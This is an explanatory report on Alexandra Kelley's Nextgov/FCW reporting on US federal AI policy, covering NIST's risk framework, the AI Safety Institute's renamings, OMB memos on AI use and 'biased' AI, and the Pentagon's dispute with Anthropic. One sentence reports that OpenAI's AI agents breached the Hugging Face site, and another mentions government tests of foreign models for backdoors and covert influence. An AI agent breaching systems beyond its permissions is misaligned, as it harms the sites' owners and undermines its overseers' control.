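# Alexandra Kelley's reporting on US federal AI policy for Nextgov/FCW

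## Who Alexandra Kelley is and how her reporting works

Alexandra Kelley is a staff correspondent at Nextgov/FCW, a trade news site about the technology that the US government buys, runs and regulates. She covers emerging technology from Washington, DC. These days she writes mostly about how federal agencies use artificial intelligence, what the White House tells them to do with it, and what AI laws Congress might pass. She also covers cybersecurity, data privacy and quantum technology (computers, sensors and networks that use quantum-mechanical effects).

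Kelley graduated from Kenyon College in Ohio with an English degree in 2017. Her Heinrich Böll Foundation profile lists two employers before Nextgov, the financial news service Market News International and The Hill, a Washington news outlet that covers Congress. At The Hill she covered breaking news, with a focus on Big Tech, the economy and, from late 2019, the coronavirus pandemic, according to her Nextgov/FCW biography. She then moved to Nextgov.

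She has also been a Transatlantic Media Fellow of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation close to the Green party. The fellowship helps journalists from North America report on Europe, and German journalists report on North America. The foundation's *Transatlantic Media Fellowships* page lists awards for 2026 of $4,000 for a reporting trip or $2,000 for research without travel, and includes digital policy among the supported fields.

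### Nextgov/FCW and its sister sites

Nextgov/FCW combines two former rivals. FCW began in 1987 as a print weekly on the business of federal IT, and Nextgov followed in 2008, according to Nextgov/FCW's *About* page. GovExec, which already owned Nextgov, bought FCW in September 2021 and at first kept them separate, with Nextgov covering emerging technology and FCW covering procurement, policy and the business side. Washington Technology's *NextGov, FCW to combine editorial operations* (2023) reported the end of this split, which the editors had decided was bad for readers and customers. Kelley's beat spans both publications' former areas, since a White House instruction on buying AI involves technology, procurement and politics.

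Kelley is one of four staff reporters named on Nextgov/FCW's *Contact Us* page, along with Natalie Alms, David DiMolfetta and Edward Graham. She has shared bylines with all three. If a copy of a Nextgov/FCW article is missing its byline, any of the four could have written it.

GovExec grew out of Government Executive, a magazine for senior federal officials that first appeared in 1969. David Bradley, the chairman of Atlantic Media, owned the group from 1997 until 2020. MediaPost's *Atlantic Media's Government Executive Media Group Sells Controlling Stake* identified the buyer as Growth Catalyst Partners, a private-equity firm. The group's audience figures come from marketing: Growth Catalyst Partners (2020) put it at over two million "government influencers", and GovExec now advertises a reach of more than four million government decision-makers.

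The readership includes officials who run government technology and companies that want to sell to them. GovExec describes its business as serving those companies by tracking more than 40,000 contracting opportunities and selling data on how agencies buy. This helps explain why Kelley writes stories such as "Microsoft Fabric integration platform launches for select federal customers", about a data product entering preview on a government cloud. A general newspaper would probably skip that story, but it is useful to a federal IT manager or a competitor of Microsoft.

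Some of Kelley's stories also run on GovExec's main site, on Defense One, which covers the military and national security, and on Route Fifty, which covers state and local government. Sharing stories this way is company practice, and Defense One also has an archive of stories by Alms. Another GovExec title, Washington Technology, covers government contractors and shares resources with Nextgov/FCW. It runs some of the newsroom's work, since a George Mason University list of articles credits a September 2025 item there to Alms, but Kelley's own archives are on the other sites.

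The same story can run under different headlines at different outlets. GovExec ran Kelley's report on the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's store of research papers, as "Defense tech office cuts staff down to 40". Defense One ran it as "Pentagon slashes staff of R&D repository by nearly 80%". The figures are consistent, since a cut of almost 80 percent that leaves 40 people implies an earlier staff of a little under 200, but the first headline sounds like a reorganization and the second like a purge. GovExec's summary gives the Pentagon's stated aim of returning the office to its "core statutory mission", while Defense One's includes administration officials' description of the office as unfocused. A headline is therefore not reliable evidence of Kelley's attitude, or even of her word choice.

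### Eighty archive entries

Kelley's four author archives, on Nextgov/FCW, GovExec, Defense One and Route Fifty, are the most reliable list of what she has written. Each has twenty entries, mostly undated, with a headline, a one-sentence summary and a byline. Three stories appear twice, so there are 77 different stories in all. The duplicates are one on the staff cuts just described, one on Homeland Security guidance for AI in critical infrastructure, and one on the Presidential AI Challenge, an education initiative. None of the stories is an opinion piece, and the opinions in them come from the officials, lawmakers and advocates she quotes.

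The seventy-seven entries are a small part of Kelley's work. The twenty on Nextgov/FCW all date from 2026, and four are installments of a weekly column, so the page probably covers only a month or two. At that pace she would write well over a hundred stories a year. The other three archives go back further because those sites publish only some of her work. Defense One's includes stories from Joe Biden's presidency.

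The sites also choose stories that suit their readers. Half of the Route Fifty entries touch on whether states may regulate AI. About a third of the GovExec entries are about staff cuts, resignations or other turnover at federal agencies. The four archives contain five stories mainly about quantum technology, and three of those are on Defense One. Topic counts from these lists therefore reflect the choices of several sites' editors as well as Kelley's, and a subject's absence from all four is weak evidence that she never wrote about it.

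### Four kinds of story

Most of the entries fall into four rough categories, which Nextgov/FCW does not itself use. Some pieces fit none of them, such as a feature on Oak Ridge National Laboratory's use of diamonds to connect quantum and classical computers. The categories still help a reader who wants to cite Kelley's work, because what a story can support depends a good deal on where its information came from.

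Many stories report what an official said in public. In "Commerce official warns of obsolescence without AI adoption", Matheus Passos, a senior Commerce adviser on technology and strategy, argues that losing jobs to AI is a smaller threat than falling behind by failing to adopt it. The story is good evidence that Passos holds this view, or at least that he was willing to state it in public. Whether he is right about jobs is a question for labor economists. "Pentagon CTO wants AI on every desktop in 6 to 9 months" records a target that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, set for himself, and only later reporting could establish whether he met it. Another Defense One story, "US government will ingest all federal data into AI models, WH tech director says", establishes that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said this would happen, but not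 whether any agency has handed over its data.

Other stories summarize a new document, such as a report, an official statement, a letter to Congress or a court ruling. For example, "Intelligence agencies warn of China's large-scale AI model distillation efforts" reports that three agencies jointly accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies said the companies had used it to extract billions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) from American models. Stories of this kind are the easiest to check, because a reader can usually get the document and compare. Here the comparison confirms that the agencies made the accusation, but the evidence behind it may remain classified.

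A document's credibility also depends on who wrote it. GovExec ran Kelley's article about a report from Google Public Sector, the arm of Google that sells to government. The report found that most federal AI projects were still pilots, held up by security concerns. That may well be correct, but a vendor has an interest in how agencies understand their obstacles. The finding would be more credible from the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. Kelley has also covered that office's report on AI bias in financial services.

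The weekly digest, "Tech bills of the week", lists technology bills that members of Congress have recently introduced. Kelley often writes it with Edward Graham; of the four installments in the Nextgov/FCW archive, two carry both names and two carry hers alone. The first bill in the installment headlined "Tech bills of the week: Ban on AI superintelligence; AI oversight at the Pentagon" would prohibit work on superintelligent AI and temporarily pause the development of advanced systems. Installments like this are a convenient record of what lawmakers proposed and when, and a year of them would give a fair picture of which concerns members of Congress had taken up. They are a poor guide to what will become law, because introducing a bill takes little effort and most bills die in committee without a vote.

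Kelley's stories are hardest to weigh when they rely on unnamed sources. Three of the 77 headlines mention such sources. A recent one, "Lawmakers clash on safety testing language for in-development AI legislation, people familiar say", is about a disagreement between senior members of the Senate Commerce Committee over "catastrophic risk" from AI. The other two are about mass firings under the Trump administration, one at the agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile and the other at CISA, the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency. Kelley wrote the CISA story with David DiMolfetta.

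Anonymous sources can reveal things that nobody will yet say on the record. In a story about layoffs, employees have a clear reason to stay anonymous, since they may lose their jobs for talking. People close to a negotiation may have other motives, such as putting pressure on the opposing side, and readers who do not know the source cannot allow for that. Some stories can also be checked sooner than others. The CISA report predicted cuts "in coming days", so readers could see within a week or two whether it was right, but the draft language that the senators were arguing over may never be published.

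Some stories mix these kinds of evidence. When Kelley, DiMolfetta and Eric Katz reported that the National Science Foundation had fired 168 employees, GovExec's summary quoted an internal email from a worker complaining that the director had been "conveniently absent". The email is a document, but outsiders could not usually request it and check it.

### The offices and rules she covers

How much a new document matters depends on who issued it and who has to obey it. A few bodies come up constantly in Kelley's stories. One is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and measures technology but doesn't regulate anyone. Its best-known work on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. NIST also houses the body that the Biden administration set up as the AI Safety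 Institute to test advanced models.

Two White House offices also matter. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees agency spending and management and issues memos telling agencies how to buy and use AI. The instruction reported in Kelley's "White House instructs agencies to stop using 'biased' AI", which GovExec ran, came from OMB and concerned the language models that contractors supply to government. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Kratsios directs, advises the president and publishes plans and principles, but it has much less direct control over agencies than OMB.

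Congress does most of its detailed work in committees, each with its own subjects. Committees hold hearings and amend bills in sessions called markups. At one hearing, Elham Tabassi (2022) explained NIST's program to a subcommittee of the House science committee in her testimony, *Trustworthy AI*. Committees also investigate. Kelley reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened a committee inquiry by writing to OpenAI's chief executive after the company's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A committee can demand answers and approve a bill, but the bill still has to pass both chambers.

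These bodies produce rules of very different strength.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Who must follow it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | An expert agency such as NIST | Nobody, unless a contract or a binding rule adopts it | The agency rewrites or withdraws it |
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies | A later president revokes it, or a court blocks it |
| OMB memo | OMB | Federal agencies, and their suppliers through contract terms | OMB replaces or rescinds it |
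| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Whoever the text covers, including companies and states | Congress repeals it, or a court strikes it down |

Headlines obscure these differences because "guidance", "framework" and "order" can all sound like commands. A White House "framework" addressed to Congress, such as the one Kelley covered for Route Fifty, is a set of recommendations that changes no law. An executive order binds agencies, but it can affect private companies only indirectly, through powers Congress has already given the executive branch or through the terms of government contracts.

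One policy instrument often leads to another. NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence* lists congressional mandates and executive orders among the reasons for the agency's AI work. The section of federal law on that work, in Justia's copy, names subjects such as resistance to adversarial attacks, benchmarks for accuracy and transparency, and documentation of how developers train and test their models. NIST cites the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 as its instruction to write the risk framework, which Congress made voluntary for companies.

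## NIST's AI framework and the AI Safety Institute

Six Nextgov/FCW stories cover NIST's AI work from January 2023, when the agency published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), to July 2026. Kelley wrote at least three of them. Her Defense One archive lists one from December 2023 on the need for shared definitions and one from November 2024 on a national security task force. The web page for a July 2026 story on a testing platform names her as its author. Copies of the other three, which cover the framework's launch, the AI Safety Institute's early plans and the institute's renaming, carry no byline, and none of her four archives lists them. She may have written them, since the archives also omit the July 2026 story, but without better evidence they can be attributed only to Nextgov/FCW.

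### The framework's four functions

NIST spent 18 months on the AI Risk Management Framework and intended it for any kind of AI in any sector. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) described the framework's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Suppose a state agency buys a tool that reads applications for food assistance and flags those that look ineligible. To govern, the agency decides who answers for the tool, who may switch it off and how staff should report problems. Nextgov/FCW described this function as the foundation for the others, a culture of preventing risk. To map, the agency writes down what the tool is for, what good it should do and where it may fail. If the developer trained it on online applications, it may misread paper forms. To measure, staff test how often the tool flags people who qualify, and ask outside experts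 and users to check the results. To manage, the agency funds and staffs fixes, such as having a caseworker review every flag, and makes sure they stay in place.

Nextgov/FCW also reported NIST's warning that a metric may reflect something unrelated to the harm it is meant to measure. Few appeals against the tool's decisions might mean that it makes few mistakes, or that rejected applicants don't know they can appeal.

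The article presents mapping, measuring and managing as successive steps, but NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) presents a looser order. Governing applies throughout an organization's work on risk, while the other three apply to a particular system at particular points in its life. For example, if the rules on food assistance changed a year after launch, the agency would have to map its tool again.

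The summary also lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, which the article omits. Such a system is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. The four functions are a procedure for working toward these qualities and set no minimum standard, so an agency could carry out all four and still accept a high error rate.

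Everyone quoted in the article supported the framework. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, introduced it. Alondra Nelson of OSTP, the White House science office, praised it for considering AI's effects on people and said her office had contributed to it. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, welcomed its attention to rights, and Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, also sent congratulations. Navrina Singh is the chief executive of Credo AI, which sells software for overseeing AI systems. Most of her customers wanted help putting responsible AI into practice, and she thought the framework's "govern" function had served them well. Their next step was to apply the framework's other three functions to specific uses. Singh had a commercial interest in the framework's success, but her remark suggests that companies found it easier to assign responsibility for AI than to test it.

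The article quotes no critic, which is common in coverage of a launch event. It does report that adopting the framework brings no penalty or reward, as with the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. That is the obvious starting point for a critic, who might ask why a company with a risky product would adopt it.

### Definitions before metrics

Measuring a system's bias also requires agreement on what "bias" means. Kelley's December 2023 story *NIST wants a dictionary of AI development*, which Defense One ran, covered a talk by Elham Tabassi at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI governance. Tabassi, then an associate director in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, argued that agreeing on terms should take priority over developing metrics. Her example was bias, which people may understand differently in healthcare, self-driving cars and finance.

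The problem can arise even within a single use of AI. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two counties apply for food assistance, and 800 qualify in the first county but only 600 in the second. The screening tool wrongly flags 10 percent of the qualified applicants in each county and flags everyone who doesn't qualify, so it clears 720 people in the first county and 540 in the second. An evaluator who defines bias as unequal error rates among qualified applicants will find none, while one who defines it as unequal approval rates will find a gap of 18 percentage points. Better data can't settle their disagreement, because they are measuring different things.

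Tabassi also wanted evaluations to consider the people who use a system and its effects on society, as well as its technical performance. For example, the same screening tool is more dangerous in an office where caseworkers accept every flag than in one where they check them first. She acknowledged that it was hard to reconcile the recommendations of quantitative scientists with those of social scientists, but thought democratic standards required it.

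NIST had published *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (2023), a guide to the making of its AI glossary, nine months before Kelley's story, although the headline suggests that it was only starting on a dictionary. Tabassi was also one of six experts behind the shared US and European vocabulary in *Terminology and Taxonomy*, by Dunietz, Hasselbalch and colleagues. Kelley's opening sentence, in which NIST's leaders are "reiterating" the need for common terms, is more accurate than the headline, but the story mentions neither document. Washington Technology ran a lightly edited version as *Why NIST is prioritizing creating a dictionary of AI development* (2023), which also omits both documents. The work has been slow, and NIST's *Glossary* page still offers a trial version in a spreadsheet and promises a final one later.

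### The AI Safety Institute's first year

Kelley's December 2023 story ends with the duties that President Biden's executive order on AI gave NIST, including running a new AI Safety Institute. The institute's first director was Elizabeth Kelly. Nextgov/FCW's *NIST’s new AI safety institute to focus on synthetic content, international outreach* describes her early plans and covers a panel discussion in March 2024. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, hosted the panel.

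Elizabeth Kelly described three pillars of the institute's work. The first was testing and evaluation, mostly building test beds, which are controlled environments for trying out models. The second was safety and security protocols, where the institute would look for faults in models and for effective remedies. The third was guidance on synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound or video made by AI. Researchers would study watermarks (hidden signals that mark a file as AI-made), records of a file's origin, and ways to detect fakes. OMB would help bring these methods into federal agencies.

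She also wanted to work with allies, including Japan and the United Kingdom, which already had safety institutes. They would try to make their guidance compatible, so that companies faced similar expectations in each country, and share research on open questions such as which tests work best.

Her emphasis had shifted by June 2024, when she and Tabassi presented the slides in *AI Innovation Lab* (2024). The three headings were now testing, guidance and research. Testing meant giving the government its own ability to examine the most advanced models, starting with capabilities that could threaten national security. Synthetic content had become one item under guidance. Someone who had read only the March story would overestimate watermarking's importance to the institute and underestimate the institute's interest in national security.

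The March story also gives a doubtful date, February 2024, for the institute's establishment. The timeline in Tabassi's slides shows that the vice president announced the institute in November 2023, and Kelley's December 2023 story mentions it. In February 2024, Elizabeth Kelly became director and NIST announced the members of the institute's consortium, which included companies, universities and civil society groups. The reporter may have counted this as the start. It is safest to cite November 2023 for the announcement and February 2024 for the director's appointment.

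In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, which Kelley covered in *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security*, published by Defense One. Its members came from the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and its national laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. Each would help test models in its own field. The arrangement makes sense because a weapons scientist is better placed than NIST's measurement experts to judge whether a chatbot's answer about plutonium is dangerous.

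Most of the story follows the agency's announcement, and its only quotation is from the press release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* has more about the taskforce's work. The institute would chair the group, and members would develop new tests together, assess national security risks and carry out red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave. Kelley's main addition was political context that was not in the press release. She warned that the institute's future was in doubt because Donald Trump had just won the election and intended to repeal Biden's order.

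### From AISI to CAISI

Trump repealed the order, but the institute survived. On May 29, 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute would be renamed and that an early draft of the announcement left its responsibilities largely unchanged. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety."

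Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* called the rebranding a "major change". According to the story, the center would focus more on the potential of commercial AI, support the administration's light-touch approach to regulation, and represent the United States against "burdensome" foreign rules. It would stay at NIST and continue to write guidance, test models and coordinate with other agencies. It would also seek voluntary agreements with developers, like those OpenAI and Anthropic had already made with the old institute.

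To show the difference, Nextgov/FCW cited Elizabeth Kelly's March 2024 remarks about reducing risks, watermarking and cooperating with allies. The comparison is fair, but her June 2024 slides would have made the change look smaller because they already put national security first in testing. So would TRAINS, which covered cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats before Trump took office. The table below compares the June 2024 plans with the six tasks in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

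| Subject | AI Safety Institute, June 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Direct tests of advanced models, starting with threats to national security | Voluntary agreements and tests, focused on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Guidance | Testing, safety and security measures, and detection of synthetic content | Security guidelines and voluntary industry standards, with no mention of synthetic content |
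| Work abroad | Shared guidance and research with other safety institutes | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign rules, and US dominance of international standards |
| Foreign AI systems | Not in the plan | Tests of adversaries' systems for backdoors and covert influence |

Nextgov/FCW's story on the department's statement omits the work on adversaries' AI, although this takes up much of two of the six tasks in the statement and became one of the center's most visible activities. NIST has since published assessments of several Chinese models, including ones from DeepSeek and Z.ai. The story also says that the center will go on evaluating "safety", but the department's statement uses that word only in the institute's old name. The department wrote about security, vulnerabilities and threats, which leave out many of the ordinary ways that AI can harm people. For example, a benefits tool that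 wrongly turns away eligible families is unsafe for them even if no hacker can break into it.

FedScoop, a rival news site about federal technology, stressed continuity in its coverage of the same announcement. According to its article *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the new name signaled a move away from safety and toward rapid development, but the body's main role appeared "more or less the same". The article described the renaming as one of several cases in which Biden-era activities had continued under Trump despite the change in rhetoric. In an opinion piece a month later, Paulo Carvao (2025) disagreed and saw a "deeper change in national priorities", from reducing long-term risks to innovation, speed and global competition.

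FedScoop was right about the tasks, since most have recognizable predecessors, but later evidence supports Carvao on their purpose. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the center's five focus areas. The first two were spreading AI through the US economy and making conditions abroad favorable to American AI, and the others were tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. None is about protecting the public from American AI in general, though secure deployment comes closest. A center with these priorities can still run the old tests, but it may choose different models to test and publish the results for different reasons.

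### The framework and the center in late 2026

Kelley returned to NIST's testing in July 2026 with *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, which reported on the AI Technology Evaluation. This voluntary program tests models on data they haven't seen before, because a model trained on the test questions may simply reproduce memorized answers. Data providers submit unpublished datasets, each with a suitable task, and developers submit models. The first round, due to start in August, would test how well models that handle both images and text can analyze images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Kelley described the program as focused on safety, but the initial tasks seem to test mainly competence.

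The story, which Defense One also ran, ends with an apparent mistake. Kelley wrote that the Commerce Department had announced a "renegotiated deal" with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the agreements with those companies as new and uses "renegotiated" for earlier partnerships, presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic. The difference matters because new agreements mean that the center gained access to more companies' models under Trump.

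On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order on "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI, and by the next day NIST had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence*. CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The tasks on NIST's CAISSI page are nearly word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the new name doesn't seem to reflect a new interest in machines far more capable than people.

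Control of the center may be changing more than its tasks. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cited two former officials who said the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might soften findings to suit the industry, while others thought closeness to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The center has no permanent director and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The accounts of the reporting arrangement depend on unnamed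 sources, but they are consistent with each other.

The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, which seems too sweeping. NIST's news list includes an item on a Z.ai model released in mid-August, and the center is now taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", the extra ability AI gives a user. In late October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covered DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that the AI company Scale developed with the center. None of this answers the narrower question Congress began asking in August, of why the center had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain systems performed.

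TRAINS had grown to more than ten participating agencies as of May 2026, according to NIST, which updated its original announcement but did not name the new agencies.

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the AI RMF, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice on NIST's website. NIST has also been adding guides for particular uses. It published one on generative AI in 2024, and in April 2026 it outlined another for operators of critical infrastructure. The revision could just delete some words, or it could weaken the framework's treatment of fairness, which might give agencies that follow it less reason to check whether a benefits tool makes more mistakes with some groups than with others.

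Kelley's Nextgov/FCW archive has no headline about the revision, the growth of TRAINS or the center's latest name. Its entries are undated but seem to come from around September 2026, since in one a congressman is pushing for a September markup. Most or all of them may therefore predate the new name. Her colleague Christian Robles wrote Nextgov/FCW's story on the September order, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Kelley may have covered the revision and the growth of TRAINS earlier, as both began before the period the archive covers. Her closest recent story is the one about senators' disagreement over safety testing.

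## White House orders and AI use in federal agencies

Federal agencies may ignore NIST's framework, but they have to follow OMB's instructions. To change how agencies use AI, a president sets the aim in an executive order, OMB writes a memo with duties and deadlines, and each agency rewrites its rules and contracts. Outsiders know that OMB settles the details, and two of the three stories about OMB in Kelley's GovExec archive are about letters asking it to act. The third is about a memo.

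### From Biden's rules to Trump's

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. It set out five voluntary principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. President Biden's October 2023 executive order made many of them binding within government by directing the Office of Management and Budget to write minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety.

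*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) describes the memo that OMB issued in March 2024. Agencies had to test covered AI systems in realistic conditions, monitor them and offer human review to people who contested a decision. If a system didn't meet the memo's minimum practices by December 1, 2024, the agency had to stop using it until it did. The rules covered chatbots as well as simple statistical models, including one that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to score patients' health risks.

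Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and gave OMB sixty days to rewrite the memo. The replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), came out on April 3. The White House (2025) quoted Lynne Parker, then OSTP's principal deputy director, as saying that the revised memos would remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". Much of the old memo survived, however, and Parker had worked on AI policy both in Trump's first term and under Biden.

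Friedler and Selbst compared the two texts. Both define AI the same way and require chief AI officers, public inventories of AI uses and minimum safeguards for the riskiest systems. Agencies must still stop using a system that doesn't meet those safeguards. Revoking Biden's order couldn't remove all of this, because in the AI in Government Act of 2020 Congress had told OMB to write guidance. The inventories date back to an order Trump signed in December 2020.

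The cuts mostly affect individuals. Agencies no longer have to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, or let them opt out. OMB removed election systems and many uses in education, such as detecting cheating, from its list of systems it presumes are risky. It also removed the words "equity" and "bias". Biden's memo had required agencies to reduce harmful bias whether or not it was illegal, while Trump's mentions only effects that may break the law. His administration also rejects disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its results, even if they were unintended.

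Friedler co-wrote the Blueprint and contributed to Biden's memo, so she has a reason to see their influence as lasting. But the article quotes enough of both memos for readers to check the comparison, and it doesn't play down the cuts. An official who maintains an agency's AI inventory would have noticed little change, but a veteran whom a risk score wrongly rated as healthy might never learn that the score existed, even though they could still appeal.

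### What OMB told agencies about "biased" AI

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 pushed agencies to adopt AI faster. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, a White House web page, lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan also recommended that agencies repeal internal policies that slow AI adoption. Michael Kratsios wanted them to do so within a year, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet.

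On July 23 Trump also signed an order published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order says that one AI model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images, and that another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements. Its binding requirements apply to large language models, which agencies may buy only if the models meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that indicate any uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" prohibits manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

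The order gave OMB 120 days, until November 20, to issue guidance. OMB issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) three weeks late, on December 11. The memo repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". Its wording is therefore more even-handed than the order's, although the order still applies.

*White House instructs agencies to stop using ‘biased’ AI* (2025) covers the memo's two principles and its March 2026 deadline for new procedures. Kelley reported that the memo requires agencies to get information from vendors but advises against demanding model weights (the numbers that determine a model's output). She also noted that some experts fear that excluding models for their political output could harm free speech. The story dates the memo to a Tuesday, so it is safer to cite the date on the memo itself.

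The OMB memo mostly changes what agencies must ask for when they buy a product. It does not require them to stop using any product, so the headline overstates what OMB did.

| Who | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies signing new contracts | Require compliance with both principles | Every solicitation or order after December 11, 2025 |
| Agencies with existing contracts | Add the same terms where practicable | Before using an option to extend the contract |
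| Agencies' purchasing offices | Update procedures and give staff a way to report violations | March 11, 2026 |
| Vendors | Supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way to send feedback | When an agency asks for bids |

Suppose the Social Security Administration wants a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, and a reseller offers one built on another company's model. The agency must ask for the four items in the table's last row. Because the public will use the chatbot, the agency may also ask for the hidden instructions that shape the model's answers, or the results of tests that compare how the model answers matched political questions. It can ask about training outside the United States and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators. The reseller may not have all this information, and OMB acknowledges that much depends on whether the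 original developer cooperates.

Suppose an employee finds that the chatbot adds political commentary to its answers about retirement age. She reports it, and the agency tells the vendor. If the vendor doesn't fix it within a reasonable time after being asked, the agency can end the contract and, under Trump's order, charge the vendor for removing the system.

The memo does not define how much slant is too much. Axios had already raised this problem in July in *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* (2025), asking who would decide what counted as an acceptable answer. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) criticized OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both criticisms seem right. Trump's order even allows vendors to meet part of the neutrality principle by disclosing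 a model's instructions or test results, so a company with good documentation may face little risk.

Kelley's story does not cover the memo's exceptions for national security systems and for models that agencies get under free, open-source licenses. The memo's rules expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

### Another meaning of bias

Fifteen months earlier, Kelley had covered a different kind of bias in *Senate Dems ask OMB for more regulations, support to mitigate algorithm bias* (2024), about a letter from Senators Edward Markey and Chuck Schumer to Shalanda Young, Biden's OMB director. The senators worried about algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a mortgage, a college place or hospital treatment. In the Senate Democrats' copy of the letter, they ask OMB to require a civil rights office at every agency that uses AI for such decisions, to have these offices hire experts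 in algorithmic discrimination, and to encourage further safeguards. Kelley also reported that the senators wanted evidence that people could opt out.

The senators saw bias as a difference in how a system treated groups of people, which usually becomes visible only across many decisions, as with the food-assistance tool's unequal approval rates. Trump's order mainly concerns the slant of a model's answers, which a user may be able to spot in a single reply. A tool that ranks job applicants and rejects more qualified women than men would worry the senators, but the December memo might not cover it, since many such tools aren't language models. A chatbot could break Trump's rule without denying anyone a job or benefit, for example by adding a lecture on systemic racism to an answer about taxes.

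The two meanings overlap, because Trump's order also condemns discrimination by race or sex, but they conflict over unequal results that nobody intended. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI. A vendor that adjusted a language model to narrow a gap between racial groups might please the senators but still have to persuade a federal buyer that the adjustment wasn't ideological.

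OMB's April 2025 memo removed the opt-out requirement that the senators had wanted agencies to show they were meeting. The word "bias" returned in December, but it mainly meant political slant. In January 2026, Markey took the demand for civil rights offices to Congress in the U.S. Senate's *Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2026* (2026).

Kelley doesn't compare the two meanings of "bias" in either story. Each story mostly reports the contents of a document, and the 2024 one quotes nobody who thought the senators' demands were excessive. A count of search results for "bias" in her work would combine coverage of two nearly opposite campaigns.

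### The disputes over Grok and Anthropic

Kelley reported that advocacy groups had asked OMB to bar Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, from federal use. The groups cited vulnerabilities and biased outputs, according to GovExec's summary. The story's place in the archive suggests that their letter came before the December memo. Their complaint about bias would fit the memo's language well, but the reporting process that OMB created is for agency users, not outside organizations.

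The government tried to exclude Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that Anthropic had refused to allow unrestricted military use of its technology because it feared mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In February 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

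Anthropic sued in March. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California soon blocked both the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk and Trump's ban on federal use of its products, CBS News reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. The designation was meant to apply to private contractors as well as the Pentagon.

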